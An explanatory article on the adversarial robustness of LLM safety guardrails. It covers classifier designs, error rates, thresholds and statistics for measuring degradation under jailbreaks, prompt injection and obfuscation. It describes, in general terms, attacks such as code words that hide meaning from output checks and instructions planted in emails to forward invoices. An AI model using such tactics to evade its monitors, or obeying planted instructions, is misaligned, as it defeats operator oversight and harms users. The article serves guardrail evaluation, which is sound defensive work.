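# Adversarial robustness of LLM safety guardrails: graceful degradation and catastrophic failure under attack

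## What a safety guardrail does and what is used against it

A safety guardrail is a component outside a large language model (LLM) that classifies the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use guardrails to catch harmful requests, harmful answers, and instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or email the model reads. Developers usually also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. That training is not robust enough by itself, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for adding a separate monitor to Google's models.

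Adversarial robustness is how well a guardrail keeps working when someone tries to defeat it. A guardrail that catches nearly every harmful request in ordinary traffic may miss many when users disguise them. Detection may decline gradually, with errors that people can notice and repair (graceful degradation), or it may collapse (catastrophic failure).

### Where the guardrail sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, sorts them by when they act: before the model receives the request, while it computes an answer, or after it has produced one. A guardrail either allows or blocks, and when it blocks, the user sees a stock refusal instead of the answer. Deployed systems often check both the request and the answer. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where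 P is the user's prompt, the inner filter checks the input, and the outer filter checks the output.

Suppose one user of such a system wants a letter that will frighten a former colleague into leaving town. Another wants a firm letter to a landlord who has kept a deposit, and mentions threatening legal action. The first letter reaches the user only if the input check, the model's own refusal and the output check all fail. If the input check recognises the request, it blocks it before it reaches the model. If the user has wrapped the request in a fictional setting and the input check lets it through, the model may still refuse. If the model writes the letter, the output check can examine the finished threat and withhold it.

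The tenant's request has to pass the same checks. The word "threatening" might trip the input check, or the draft's stern tone might trip the output check, and each extra check adds another chance of a wrongful refusal. If two checks each flag 1% of harmless requests, independently of each other, together they flag 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. A second check also reduces misses. Two checks that each miss 20% of harmful requests would both miss only 4%, again if their errors were independent. That independence isn't guaranteed, because a disguise that gets past one check may well get past the other.

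Separate checks on the request and the answer can also miss attacks that depend on both. A user can set up a code in the request so that innocent words in the answer stand for dangerous ones, and a classifier that reads only the answer can't detect the hidden meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers did this to an earlier Anthropic system. The researchers replaced that system's two checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The classifier first assesses the request alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) while the model is still producing it. The first version used about 50% more computation than the two checks it replaced.

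### Four designs and what each returns

Many open guardrails are language models fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. An early one is Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Meta collected 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three quarters of them, and kept the rest for testing. Llama Guard takes in a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's side or the assistant's. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. Developers who want a graded score can use the probability of that first word.

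Google's family works on one policy at a time. The ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, fine-tuned models to answer Yes or No to the question whether a text breaks a given rule, and turned the two probabilities into a score:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This is the simplest setting of the formula, which also has two adjustable constants. If Yes has probability 0.6 and No 0.2, the score is 0.75. ShieldGemma uses the user's message as context when it checks an answer. A later model in the family, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), classifies images.

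The IBM models in *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) also return Yes or No with a confidence score. They cover some faults that are not harms in the usual sense, such as an answer that the retrieved documents do not support. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for content that one platform would forbid and another allow. One version of Qwen3Guard checks the full text once it is complete, while another checks each token as the answer appears.

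Developers can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose model to act as judge. Kramár and colleagues attached each user request to a fixed detection prompt, sent both to Gemini, and extracted a decision from the reply. This method produces no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. To get scores from several GPT and GLM models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, had to ask each model to write a probability in its answer. They consider such a number weaker evidence of confidence than the probabilities a model assigns to its own words.

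A prompted judge is attractive because developers can change its policy just by rewriting text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a hybrid. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to judge content, but the developer supplies the policy at the time of use, and the model returns its conclusion and reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computation.

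A newer kind of judge returns probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe AI released one, Jev, in early access on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). The developer defines questions beforehand, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer. Li and colleagues describe three types of question: yes or no, a choice among up to 255 options, and a rating on two to ten levels. The vendor's recommended guardrail combines a severity rating with four yes/no questions, including whether the text is a jailbreak attempt. Ordinary code then turns the numbers into an action. The vendor acknowledges that an attacker's text can still shift the probabilities.

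Activation probes work from inside the main model. As an LLM processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, a probe flags a text when

σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X stands for the activations, f is the function learned in training, b is a constant, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little cost. The one that Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* has about 350,000 trainable parameters and scores every token of a request and its answer. The catch is access. A customer who rents a closed model over the internet cannot see its activations, so in practice the company that runs the model has to build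 the probe. Google has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

### Harmful content and planted instructions

Guardrails do two jobs that people often confuse. Content moderation means checking whether a text requests or contains something harmful. Injection detection means looking for instructions meant to redirect the model in text that arrived as data, such as an email or a search result.

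An assistant that sorts a company's email might receive a message from a stranger that includes a line telling it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. A content moderator that scores this line as safe is correct, because nothing in it is violent or illegal on its face, and the finance director might write the same words on any working day. The line is an attack because of who wrote it and where it appears. Conversely, a content moderator may flag a history article about poisons even though the article contains no instruction to anybody.

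Vendors divide the work in different ways. Microsoft's Prompt Shields detects both attacks by the user and attacks by a third party through documents, and its documentation lists the two separately. Developers can scan the model's tool results as well as the user's input. Prompt Shields reports "detected" and "filtered" as separate values because a customer may choose to log an attack without blocking it. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard each have a jailbreak category that applies only to prompts, while Meta offers a separate model, Prompt Guard, for jailbreaks and injections. Li and colleagues also test moderation and injection detection as separate tasks, with different questions and data. A good result on harmful requests is therefore little evidence that a guardrail detects planted instructions, even when it is advertised for both.

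### The four threats

In all four threats below, the attacker controls only part of the guardrail's input. The developer normally controls the policy's wording and the threshold, although an attacker may know them. TypeSafe AI, for example, publishes its recommended questions.

A jailbreak is user input written to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who controls their own messages and can approach the goal over several turns. Wang and colleagues divide single-message jailbreaks into those written by hand, those refined by an optimisation program, those generated by another LLM, and those that hide the request's intent. To succeed, a jailbreak has to get past both the guardrail and the model's own refusal training.

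In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, document, email or tool output that the model will read, and the user is often the victim. Many writers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from a user's own attempts. Microsoft (2025) says the damage can range from theft of the user's data to actions carried out with the user's credentials. Microsoft explains in a post on its own research that LLMs are vulnerable because they receive their inputs joined into a single stream and cannot reliably tell the user's commands from outside data. Some planted text targets the guardrail itself, for example by falsely claiming that another system has already approved the content.

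Obfuscation changes a text's spelling, encoding or wording while keeping its meaning recoverable. Either a user or a third party can do it, usually alongside one of the other attacks. It works when the main model can recover the meaning and the guardrail cannot, which is a real possibility when the guardrail is the smaller model. A user can also ask the model to disguise its answer, which gives the user some control over what the output check receives. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguising answers tends to make them worse.

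An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker supplies the file and so controls the pixels of an image or the waveform of a recording. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that images suit these attacks because their values vary continuously, which allows very small changes. Swapping one word for another is a much larger change. NIST also sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results, and many real cases fall in between.

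### Error rates and the threshold

Most guardrails produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system flags the text. A harmful request that scores above the threshold is a true positive, and a harmless one that does is a false positive, or false alarm. A harmful request that scores below it is a false negative, or miss. The threshold in use is called the operating point, and it determines both error rates. The invented figures below show one guardrail at three operating points, tested on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests.

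| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmful missed | Miss rate | Harmless flagged | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 960 | 40 | 4% | 800 | 8% |
| 0.50 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 200 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 300 | 30% | 20 | 0.2% |

The 4% miss rate in the first row is misleading without the 8% false-positive rate beside it. Even the 2% false-positive rate in the middle row means that most flags are wrong when harmful requests are rare, as they are in most real traffic. If 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, the guardrail at 0.50 flags 900 of them and 19,980 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 23 is right. At 0.80, about one flag in four is right, but the guardrail misses 300 harmful requests.

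Published operating points differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Alfano and colleagues allow their probe to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions chosen to be difficult, so the two percentages and their corresponding detection rates can't be compared directly. The probe flags a session at the first token that exceeds the threshold, so longer sessions have more chances of a false alarm.

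A system can have two thresholds. Jev's recommended settings send a request for review at a probability of 0.35 and act on it at 0.70. Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", has a similar use. Strict mode counts it as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored better in loose mode on one public benchmark, ToxicChat, and in strict mode on another, Aegis. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* averages each model's scores using the better mode for each benchmark, which an operator cannot do with live traffic.

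Error labels also need checking, because Xin and colleagues' formula uses "FP" to mean a harmful item that the filter lets through, which most other papers would call a false negative.

An attack normally lowers a request's score without changing the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, a harmful request that scored 0.55 needs only a slight disguise to get through, while one that scored 0.95 needs a much larger drop in its score.

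## Defining graceful degradation and choosing how to measure it

How a guardrail fails as disguises get stronger depends on how its scores are spread. If the threshold stays at 0.50 and harmful requests score evenly between 0.50 and 1.00, a disguise that lowers every score by 0.10 lets about a fifth of them through, and each further 0.10 lets through another fifth. If they all score between 0.62 and 0.68 instead, the same disguise lets none through, but one twice as strong lets them all through. A tester who tried only the weaker disguise would have called the guardrail with bunched scores perfect.

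### Where the term comes from

Engineers used the term "graceful degradation" before machine learning researchers did. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, traces it to work on systems that must keep working when some of their parts fail, citing a 1991 paper by Herlihy and Wing. When a part fails, the system should lose as little performance as possible. For example, a storage service that loses one of its three servers might respond slowly for an hour, but it shouldn't corrupt files.

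In machine learning, performance can degrade without anything breaking, because the cause is unfamiliar data. Dymond defines graceful degradation as limiting the drop in a model's performance as the data moves further from what it was trained on. The survey covers image recognition and focuses mainly on the tendency of models to be wrong with high confidence when shown unfamiliar images. A gracefully degrading model therefore also needs some way to detect when its predictions are uncertain. In one of Dymond's examples, a drone surveys a coast after a tsunami. If it can't classify an area, it could refer the area to a person to catalogue, or report that the land is flooded without naming the type of land underneath. Either response is less useful than a correct classification but much better than a confident error.

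A guardrail's task is harder than the drone's because an attacker chooses its inputs. Someone writing a jailbreak looks for inputs that the guardrail misclassifies, whereas a flood covers fields regardless of how well the drone classifies them. A failure that is very rare in ordinary traffic can therefore become the most common one within days.

A guardrail degrades gracefully when its detection falls gradually as attacks get stronger and its errors stay limited, visible or recoverable. It fails catastrophically when detection collapses, or when its errors become confident, general or unnoticed. Either condition is enough, so a guardrail whose average detection has barely moved can still have failed catastrophically if one attack now works on nearly every request.

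### Four questions about a failing guardrail

The definition raises four questions: how steeply detection falls, whether errors come with low confidence so that a reviewer could catch them, whether one successful attack carries over to other requests, and whether the misses concentrate where the harm is small. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others. The first two require some technical tools, which are introduced later. The other two are easier to show directly.

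To illustrate carry-over, suppose a tester tries 100 harmful requests with each of ten disguises. In one hypothetical result, each disguise gets a different ten requests through. In another, one disguise gets all 100 through and the other nine get none. The overall pass rate is 10% in both cases, and an attacker with all ten disguises can get any request through. But a disguise that works on every request is a universal jailbreak, which others can use once one person finds and posts it. The highest pass rate of any single disguise distinguishes the two results, since it is 10% in the first and 100% in the second. The operator does, however, have only one disguise to learn to block in the second case.

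*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tests whether the prompt injections that detectors miss are less harmful than the ones they catch, using three publicly released detectors. Biswas planted instructions in documents and gave them to two small open models with no other defence. About 41% of the instructions worked on one model and 43% on the other. For the two better detectors, missed instructions worked about as often as caught ones (38–44% versus 37–46%, with overlapping error ranges). These two detectors missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked.

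Whether an attack works is only part of how much harm it does, though. In this test, an instruction that made the model write in emoji counted the same as one that inserted a scam. A tester who is willing to grade harm can give each request a weight h and compute

harm-weighted miss rate = Σ hᵢmᵢ / Σ hᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 if the guardrail misses request i and 0 if it catches it. If a guardrail misses 20 requests of weight 1 and catches 80 of weight 5, its plain miss rate is 20% and its weighted one is under 5%. The weights are a matter of judgment, so the plain rate should stand next to the weighted one.

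### What counts as a successful attack

The simplest figure is the miss rate under attack: misses divided by all harmful requests, after the attack. It mixes up the attack's effect with the guardrail's ordinary weakness. Li and colleagues therefore count only the requests that a judge flags when nobody is attacking it:

attack success rate = (requests caught clean that pass under attack) / (requests caught clean)

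Measuring attack success only on requests the guardrail caught before the attack isolates the attack's effect, but it can make a poor guardrail look robust. Suppose one guardrail catches 90 of 100 requests without an attack and loses 18 of them under attack, while another catches only 60 and loses 6. The attack success rates are 20% and 10%, so the weaker guardrail appears twice as robust. Yet under attack it misses 46 requests, while the other misses 28. (These totals assume the attack never causes a guardrail to catch a request it had missed before, though this occasionally happens.) A test report should include both the attack success rate and the total number of requests missed under attack.

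Papers also define "attack success rate" differently. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) uses the term for the plain miss rate under attack. The weaker guardrail above would score 46% by that definition and 10% by Li and colleagues' definition.

An attacker who has several disguises can pick the best one for each request. Bassani and Sanchez measure this too, and the formula is

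worst-variant miss rate = (1/n) Σᵢ maxᵥ mᵢᵥ

where n is the number of requests and mᵢᵥ is 1 if the guardrail misses variant v of request i. A request counts as missed if any of its variants gets through. If two disguises each get 10% of requests through, the worst-variant rate is somewhere between 10% and 20%, depending on whether they work on the same requests. The rate can only rise as the tester adds variants, so nobody should compare a figure from five variants with a figure from fifty.

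Bassani and Sanchez also apply their alterations to 100 safe prompts. This control is essential, since a guardrail that flags everything misspelled will have a miss rate near zero on misspelled harmful requests. They judge the size of a drop on a scale that they describe as strict:

| Fall in performance | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.01 | Negligible |
| More than 0.01, less than 0.10 | Moderate |
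| 0.10 or more | Severe |

For a system with a check on the request and another on the answer, what matters is how often an attack passes both. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), which is about messages between vehicles and roadside equipment, divides the number of attacks that get past all the guardrails by the number tried. With two checks this equals

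joint pass rate = P(input check misses) × P(output check misses, given that the input check missed)

People tend to guess the second factor, but measuring it requires running the whole chain. If each check misses 20% of attacks on its own, but 60% of the attacks that get past the input check also get past the output check, then 12% get past both, three times as many as if the errors were independent. A tester should also record separately how often the main model refused attacks that passed the input check, or those refusals will count as guardrail blocks.

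The last of these counts is about confidence. Li and colleagues assume an operator who sends every verdict with a stated confidence below 0.7 to a human reviewer, and they ask how often an attack slips past that arrangement:

gate-bypass rate = (requests caught clean whose verdict loosens while confidence stays at 0.7 or above) / (requests caught clean)

A gate bypass isn't always an escape, because "loosens" includes a drop from block to review, where a person still sees the request. The measure also needs a confidence score that the system computes itself. Of the eight systems Li and colleagues tested, only Jev supplied one, and bypasses were rare in the attack they measured.

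### The shape of the curve

A degradation curve plots detection against attack strength. Here are two invented guardrails at three strengths.

| | Mild attack | Medium attack | Strong attack | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.783 |
| Guardrail B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.783 |

The means are equal, but only B's detection drops abruptly. It falls by 0.52 between the medium and strong attacks, while A's never falls by more than 0.15 in one step.

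More careful summaries don't necessarily help. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reduces a curve of attack success to its average height, using the area under straight lines drawn between the measured points:

nAUC = 1/(εₘ − ε₁) × Σ (yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁)/2 × (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)

The ε values are attack strengths, m is the number of strengths tested, and the y values are the rates measured at each strength. The same formula works for detection. If the three strengths are evenly spaced, A gets 0.788 and B gets 0.825. B scores higher because the formula gives each end point half the weight of the middle one, and B's collapse is at an end point. The severity scale can also favor B. Measured from the mild attack, A's loss at medium strength is 0.10, which is severe, and B's is 0.02, which is moderate. Anyone reporting a curve should therefore include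 the individual points and the largest single drop.

The shape of the curve also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. With images, a tester can increase the size of the pixel changes in equal steps. Text has no equivalent unit, so testers count altered words, attempts or hours of attacker effort, or simply rank a few named attacks by believed strength. If the strong attack in the table took fifty times as long to prepare as the medium one, B's sudden collapse might look fairly gradual when plotted against hours of work. The table's three points also can't show where between medium and strong the collapse begins.

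B is the better choice for some services. If 80% of the attacks a service receives are mild, 15% medium and 5% strong, B catches 94% of them and A catches 87%. But if attackers learn to use only the strong attack, B catches 43% and A catches 65%.

### Repeated attempts

Most services allow a user to try again. If a guardrail detects 90% of attempts and each attempt is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

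1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 0.65

If attempts are independent and a guardrail detects 99% of them, the probability that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10. At 90% detection, the probability is about 0.65, so an attacker who tries ten times will usually succeed. Raising detection from 90% to 99% therefore lowers the attacker's chance of success by much more than nine percentage points.

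Attempts are rarely independent, so the simple formula can give a figure that is too high or too low. Many classifiers always return the same score for the same text, so sending a message ten times gains the attacker nothing over sending it once. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all harmful requests never get through and the other half get through 20% of the time. The average is still 10% per attempt, but after ten attempts only 45% of requests have got through, compared with the 65% that the formula gives. Learning from each refusal has the opposite effect, because it makes the attacker's tenth attempt more likely to succeed than the first.

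Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences between requests. They study jailbreaks of language models, not guardrails alone, but the statistics carry over. Each request gets its own chance of success per attempt, and they assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. From this they derive a rule for extending a small test to a large one:

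success after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

A small α means that many requests have a near-zero chance of succeeding on any one attempt, so the success rate rises slowly with extra attempts. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the rule predicts 84% after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The rule assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method, so it doesn't cover one who switches partway through.

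They also found that the ranking of attack methods may change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

Some published comparisons of attacks ignore the number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a paper that reported 89% success for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 attempts per request and counted as successful if its best-looking answer passed, while the older one had a single final answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts to interpret any attack success rate.

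### The threshold comes first

Every measure so far depends on the operating point, and a guardrail that does well at one threshold can be nearly useless at another. The figure an operator usually needs is detection at a fixed false alarm rate:

detection at α = TPR(τ_α), where τ_α is the threshold at which FPR = α

TPR is the detection rate, FPR is the false alarm rate, and α is the false alarm rate the operator can tolerate (unrelated to the α of the beta distribution).

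Na (2026) gives an example in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* Na trained LeanGuard, a small classifier that returns a label directly, and compared it with guardrails that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. LeanGuard had an average F1 score of 82.9 on public benchmarks, and a reasoning guardrail about three times its size scored 82.05. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are right, and on that evidence an operator could choose either guardrail. But when Na set the thresholds so that each guardrail flagged 1% of harmless texts, LeanGuard detected 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guardrail 10.1%.

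Neither was under attack. The reasoning guardrail's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so the harmless texts it wrongly flags get top scores alongside the harmful ones. A threshold high enough to exclude these false alarms also excludes most of the real detections. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, because detection at a fixed false alarm rate depends only on their order. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the same clustering in a reasoning guardrail for images and text, and concludes that it leaves no room to tune a threshold when false alarms have to be rare.

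Good ordering isn't sufficient either. The AUROC, a common measure of ordering, is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Biswas prompted a general-purpose model to act as an injection detector and fixed its threshold using ordinary prompts. On one class of instructions hidden in documents, the detector had a good AUROC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks. The attacks mostly scored above the harmless documents, but nearly all the scores were below the threshold. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which is about defences against planted documents in search results, found twelve papers that give no false alarm rate at the threshold in use. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether the defence would raise too many false alarms for an operator to use it.

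The 1% rate is also specific to the sample of harmless text used to set the threshold. Biswas set each threshold using 399 harmless prompts, so about four prompts determined where the 1% cutoff fell. When Biswas ran one detector on harmless emails and tables with the same threshold, it flagged 40% of them. A tester should therefore set the threshold on harmless text that resembles the traffic the guardrail will face, and keep it unchanged once the attacks begin.

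### Whether the errors come with doubt

If a guardrail is unsure about the attacks it misses, an operator can send its unsure verdicts to a person. The usual measure of whether confidence deserves trust is the expected calibration error. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, define it by sorting N verdicts into M bins according to their confidence:

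ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

If a guardrail is on average 95% confident about the 100 verdicts in one bin and 80 of them are right, that bin's gap is 15 points. The ECE averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts. Liu and colleagues tested nine guardrails on twelve datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident. A guardrail can classify prompts well and still be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the best of the nine had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

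The ECE can also hide failures because it pools harmful and harmless texts. When attacks are rare, the harmless majority determines the result. Biswas shows that m missed attacks among N texts can add at most m/N to the pooled error, however confident the classifier was. In one test, where only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, a version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had a low pooled error of 0.062 but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone.

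Biswas proposes looking only at the misses:

S = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

where p is the probability of attack that the detector gave. An S near 1 means the detector scored the attacks it missed as almost certainly safe. Across the three detectors and several kinds of attack, the miss rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.97 while S never left the range from 0.99 to 1.00.

Part of that result follows from the thresholds. To get few false alarms, Biswas had to set them between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so S could not have been lower than 0.972 for any of the three detectors. This is still a practical problem, because an operator who treats the score as a probability and reviews everything between, say, 0.3 and 0.7 would not see any of these misses. But S should be read together with the threshold, and comparing S between detectors with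 very different thresholds is not very useful.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) uses a more direct test for an operator with a review team. Hu removes the verdicts with the lowest confidence, as if people had reviewed them, and checks whether the error rate falls on the rest. It fell for every model tested, but by very different amounts. This result depends on the order of the confidences, not on their calibration. When Hu rescaled each model's scores with a single constant, the calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the decisions and the order stayed the same, so a review team would have received the same cases.

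Hu also shows why confidence can't replace basic error rates. Among the five models in the main ranking, the one with the lowest calibration error had the highest miss rate, 54%. Another flagged 85% of harmless items. Hu's items are mostly ordinary benchmark texts, so testing robustness to attacks would require repeating the measurements on attacked requests, where confidence may rank items less accurately.

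### Noise, and how to compare two guardrails

Many robustness tests use about 100 prompts per condition, and that is few. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent items as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 90% detection on 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.03 and the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take around 3,500 prompts. On Bassani and Sanchez's 100 unsafe prompts, a single prompt is the difference between a negligible drop and a moderate one. Attack success rates are even noisier, because they are calculated only over the requests the guardrail caught in unmodified form. In Li and colleagues' phishing test, Jev caught only 62 of 100 unmodified emails, so each of its attack success rates is based on 62 emails. The standard error formula is also unreliable when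 detection is close to 0% or 100%. For a guardrail that misses none of 100 attacks, it gives a standard error of zero, even though the true miss rate could easily be 3%.

Variants of one request create a subtler error. Ten disguises of 100 requests make 1,000 rows, and the formula then gives a standard error of about 0.01. If all the variants of a request tend to pass or fail together, the test really contains 100 independent items and the error is back at 0.03. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for how similar the results are within each group:

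SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄))

where sᵢ,c is the result on item i in group c and s̄ is the overall average. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected error was three times the uncorrected one. A tester who prefers to estimate the error by resampling the data can do what *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does, and resample whole questions with all their paraphrases.

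Two guardrails should be tested on the same prompts, and the analysis should pair their results by prompt. Suppose guardrail C catches 160 of 200 attacks and guardrail D catches 148. Treated as separate experiments, the difference is 6 points, give or take 8, so it could be due to chance. Now suppose both catch the same 139 attacks and both miss the same 31. The guardrails differ only on the remaining 30, of which C alone catches 21 and D alone catches 9. Miller's paired formula uses the standard error of the prompt-by-prompt differences, which narrows the estimate to 6 points, give or take about 5, so the same data now support preferring C.

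Comparing many guardrails again raises the risk of mistaking chance differences for real ones. Ten guardrails make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about two pairs would differ "significantly" even if all ten guardrails were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and corrects for this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) uses related statistical models to estimate how difficult each test item is, which would help show whether two attack sets are equally hard.

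Some guardrails also give different verdicts on the same input. When Na had a reasoning guardrail regenerate its reasoning and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on about 5% of inputs. Li and colleagues resubmitted every unattacked case in two of their tasks two more times, and some judges' answers changed often enough to hide the effect of a weak attack. If a judge changes 8% of its verdicts on unchanged text, an attack success rate of 5% is no evidence that the attack had any effect. The easiest safeguard is to run the whole test once with an "attack" that leaves the text unchanged. A real attack has to exceed the success rate from that run.

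This instability is itself a weakness. If a blocked request has an independent 5% chance of passing the judge each time it is resent, a user who resends it ten times has a 40% chance of getting it through without disguising it. In practice, the judge's reversals probably cluster on borderline requests, so the chance of success would be higher for those and lower on average.

The labels need checking as well. Chouldechova and colleagues went through ten "harmful" prompts from the political category of a published jailbreak study. Only one, if answered, would clearly have broken the company policy it was meant to test. Two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. A guardrail that lets such prompts through may be right while the test counts a miss. If another model judges whether an attack succeeded, its errors also enter the result:

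expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate and TPR and FPR are now the judge's own. Suppose a is 50% for two systems. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one system's answers reports 60%. With 0.76 and 0.16 on the other's, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both.

### Does only the worst case count?

A security engineer might dismiss most of these measures because attackers search until something works, rather than drawing at random from a tester's list. Once they succeed, the average over all other attacks is irrelevant. On this view, guardrail B's detection rate is simply 0.43. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction between red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults) as measurement and as existence proof. One working universal jailbreak proves that the guardrail can be beaten, whatever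 its average score.

The objection seems right where attempts are free and private. Anyone can download an open guardrail and test attacks on it until one works, and Li and colleagues cite studies in which adaptive attacks broke defences that had withstood fixed attacks.

But a company that hosts its own model can limit attempts and watch them. Suppose it suspends an account after three flagged requests. The attacker then fails only if the guardrail flags the first three attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting something through under the strong attack is 92% against B and 73% against A. It is 27% at a detection rate of 0.90 and 3% at 0.99. The slope matters here because attackers who don't yet have the strong attack must spend their few attempts on weaker ones. Visibility matters too, because flagged attempts warn the operator that somebody is searching, and a low-confidence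 miss can still reach a reviewer before it does much damage.

How well this reply holds up depends on how serious the harm is. Suspended users can open new accounts, and a group can share what it learns. If a thousand people each get three tries at a guardrail that detects 99% of attempts, about thirty of them will succeed. That may be tolerable for threatening letters but not for instructions that would help someone build a weapon, where the guardrail should be judged by its worst-case figure.

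## Testing with known and new jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak test needs published attacks, unpublished attacks, and harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Leaving out any of the three can make a weak guardrail look robust.

Published attacks make results comparable, because anyone can run the same prompts through another guardrail. They are also a real threat, since a user needs no skill to copy a jailbreak from a forum. But the guardrail's developer may have trained on them. Unpublished attacks show how the guardrail handles prompts it can't have been trained on.

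*Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that handle several media, points out that a guardrail can get a high safety score by flagging prompts indiscriminately. Tests therefore need harmless prompts too. These should match the attacks in topic and form, because a guardrail that approves a question about birthday parties may still flag every piece of fiction.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give an example from Sangfor, a security company that sells a guardrail and updates it with examples from live traffic. On a new style of role-play jailbreak, the original version of the guardrail caught 97% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of the harmless prompts written in the same style. It would have looked robust in a test that used only harmful prompts. On requests for help with gambling, the same guardrail was too permissive instead,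 catching 43% of the harmful prompts and flagging 18% of the harmless ones.

### How familiar prompts inflate a score

Contamination is the presence of test items in the training data. Its effect on a detection rate is simple to write down:

measured detection = c × d_seen + (1 − c) × d_new

A guardrail's measured detection rate is c · d_seen + (1 − c) · d_new, where c is the share of test prompts that the guardrail saw in training, d_seen is its detection rate on those prompts, and d_new is its rate on the rest. If 60% of the test prompts were in the training data and the guardrail detects 98% of those but only 70% of the rest, its measured rate is 87%. An operator facing only new attacks would get a detection rate of 70%.

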